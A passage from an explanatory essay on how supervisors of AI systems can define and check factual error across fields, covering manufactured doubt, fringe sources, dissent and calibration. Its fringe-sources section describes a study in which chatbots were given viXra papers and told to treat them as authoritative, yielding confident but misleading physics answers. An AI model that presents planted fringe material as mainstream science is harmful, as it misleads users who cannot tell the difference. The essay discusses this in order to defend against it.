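Outsiders can manipulate the label too. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists, some with ties to industry, helped sustain public doubt about tobacco smoke, acid rain and global warming after the evidence had become strong. To avoid rewarding such a campaign, the supervisor should count independent specialists rather than web pages, and check who funds them and whether the dissenters have evidence that others in the field take seriously.

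A drawback of that reply is that a supervisor who is too quick to suspect bad faith will dismiss honest critics. Funding is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Fringe sources

Someone who controls the documents an AI system uses can change how it describes a field without retraining it. For *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two custom chatbots on GPT-5.1, one about gravitational waves and one about the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an online archive for alternative scientific views, and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic.

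Physicists can measure the fine-structure constant but have no accepted theory that predicts its value. The altered chatbot said the constant could be derived from the best way to pack spheres, among other things. Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on both the constant and gravitational waves, while the altered chatbot scored no more than 2 on any question about gravitational waves. The non-physicists on the team said they couldn't have told the difference without help.

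The physicists had also chosen the papers and written the questions, so the marks are less informative than they look. The study does show how little effort it takes to make a chatbot that sounds like an expert but misleads people. Because these chatbots were following instructions, it doesn't show that a few fringe papers on the web would mislead an ordinary model. A supervisor can guard against misleading answers by keeping a set of questions with well-established answers and asking them again whenever someone changes the system's documents or instructions.

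Collins and colleagues anticipated the objection that viXra papers may turn out to be right. They replied that the danger is someone secretly influencing what a system presents as mainstream science, whatever views that person inserts. A chatbot that called a theory fringe before explaining it would not pose this danger.

### Protecting correct dissent

The same objection is stronger against the consensus standard, which would have marked a model wrong for blaming ulcers on bacteria in 1982. Most dissent is wrong, so the standard will usually give the right result, but the exceptions can be valuable. If one dissenting claim in 50 is correct, a supervisor who rejects them all avoids 49 mistakes but also loses a discovery.

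The supervisor doesn't need to accept all 50 to avoid that. The model can report the consensus, then argue from the evidence for a different conclusion. That answer passes even if the dissent is wrong, as long as it describes the evidence fairly and expresses no more confidence than the evidence supports. The supervisor can log such answers, send the best-supported ones to specialists and score them again when new evidence arrives. Some of the specialists should come from outside the dominant school, because they are more likely to notice a good argument against it.

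### The case for one standard

Different rules for different fields also make oversight harder to understand. Someone who asks about diet deserves the same honesty as someone who asks about chemistry, and can't be expected to know that a 20 per cent failure rate is acceptable for diet but alarming for chemistry. A buyer comparing two systems needs a common measure. The boundaries between fields are open to dispute. A claim about the cost of a drug could belong to medicine or economics, and a developer will prefer whichever has the looser limit.

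These are good reasons to use one definition of error everywhere. The confidence standard can provide it, as long as evaluators penalise needless caution as well as overclaiming. Under this standard, a model should state the acceleration of a falling object plainly and, because the evidence differs, should say just as plainly that physicists disagree about electron pairing.

Results from Damani and colleagues offer some indirect support. After training on one set of questions, their model was also better calibrated on six other sets, covering general knowledge, mathematics and science. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong. All of these questions had accepted answers, so it is still unclear whether the benefit extends to claims that divide experts.

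The supervisor can use the same definition of error in every field while varying the failure limit and the kind of checker. For example, the supervisor can use automatic checks for settled claims and specialists for contested ones, and publish the error rate for each type of check.
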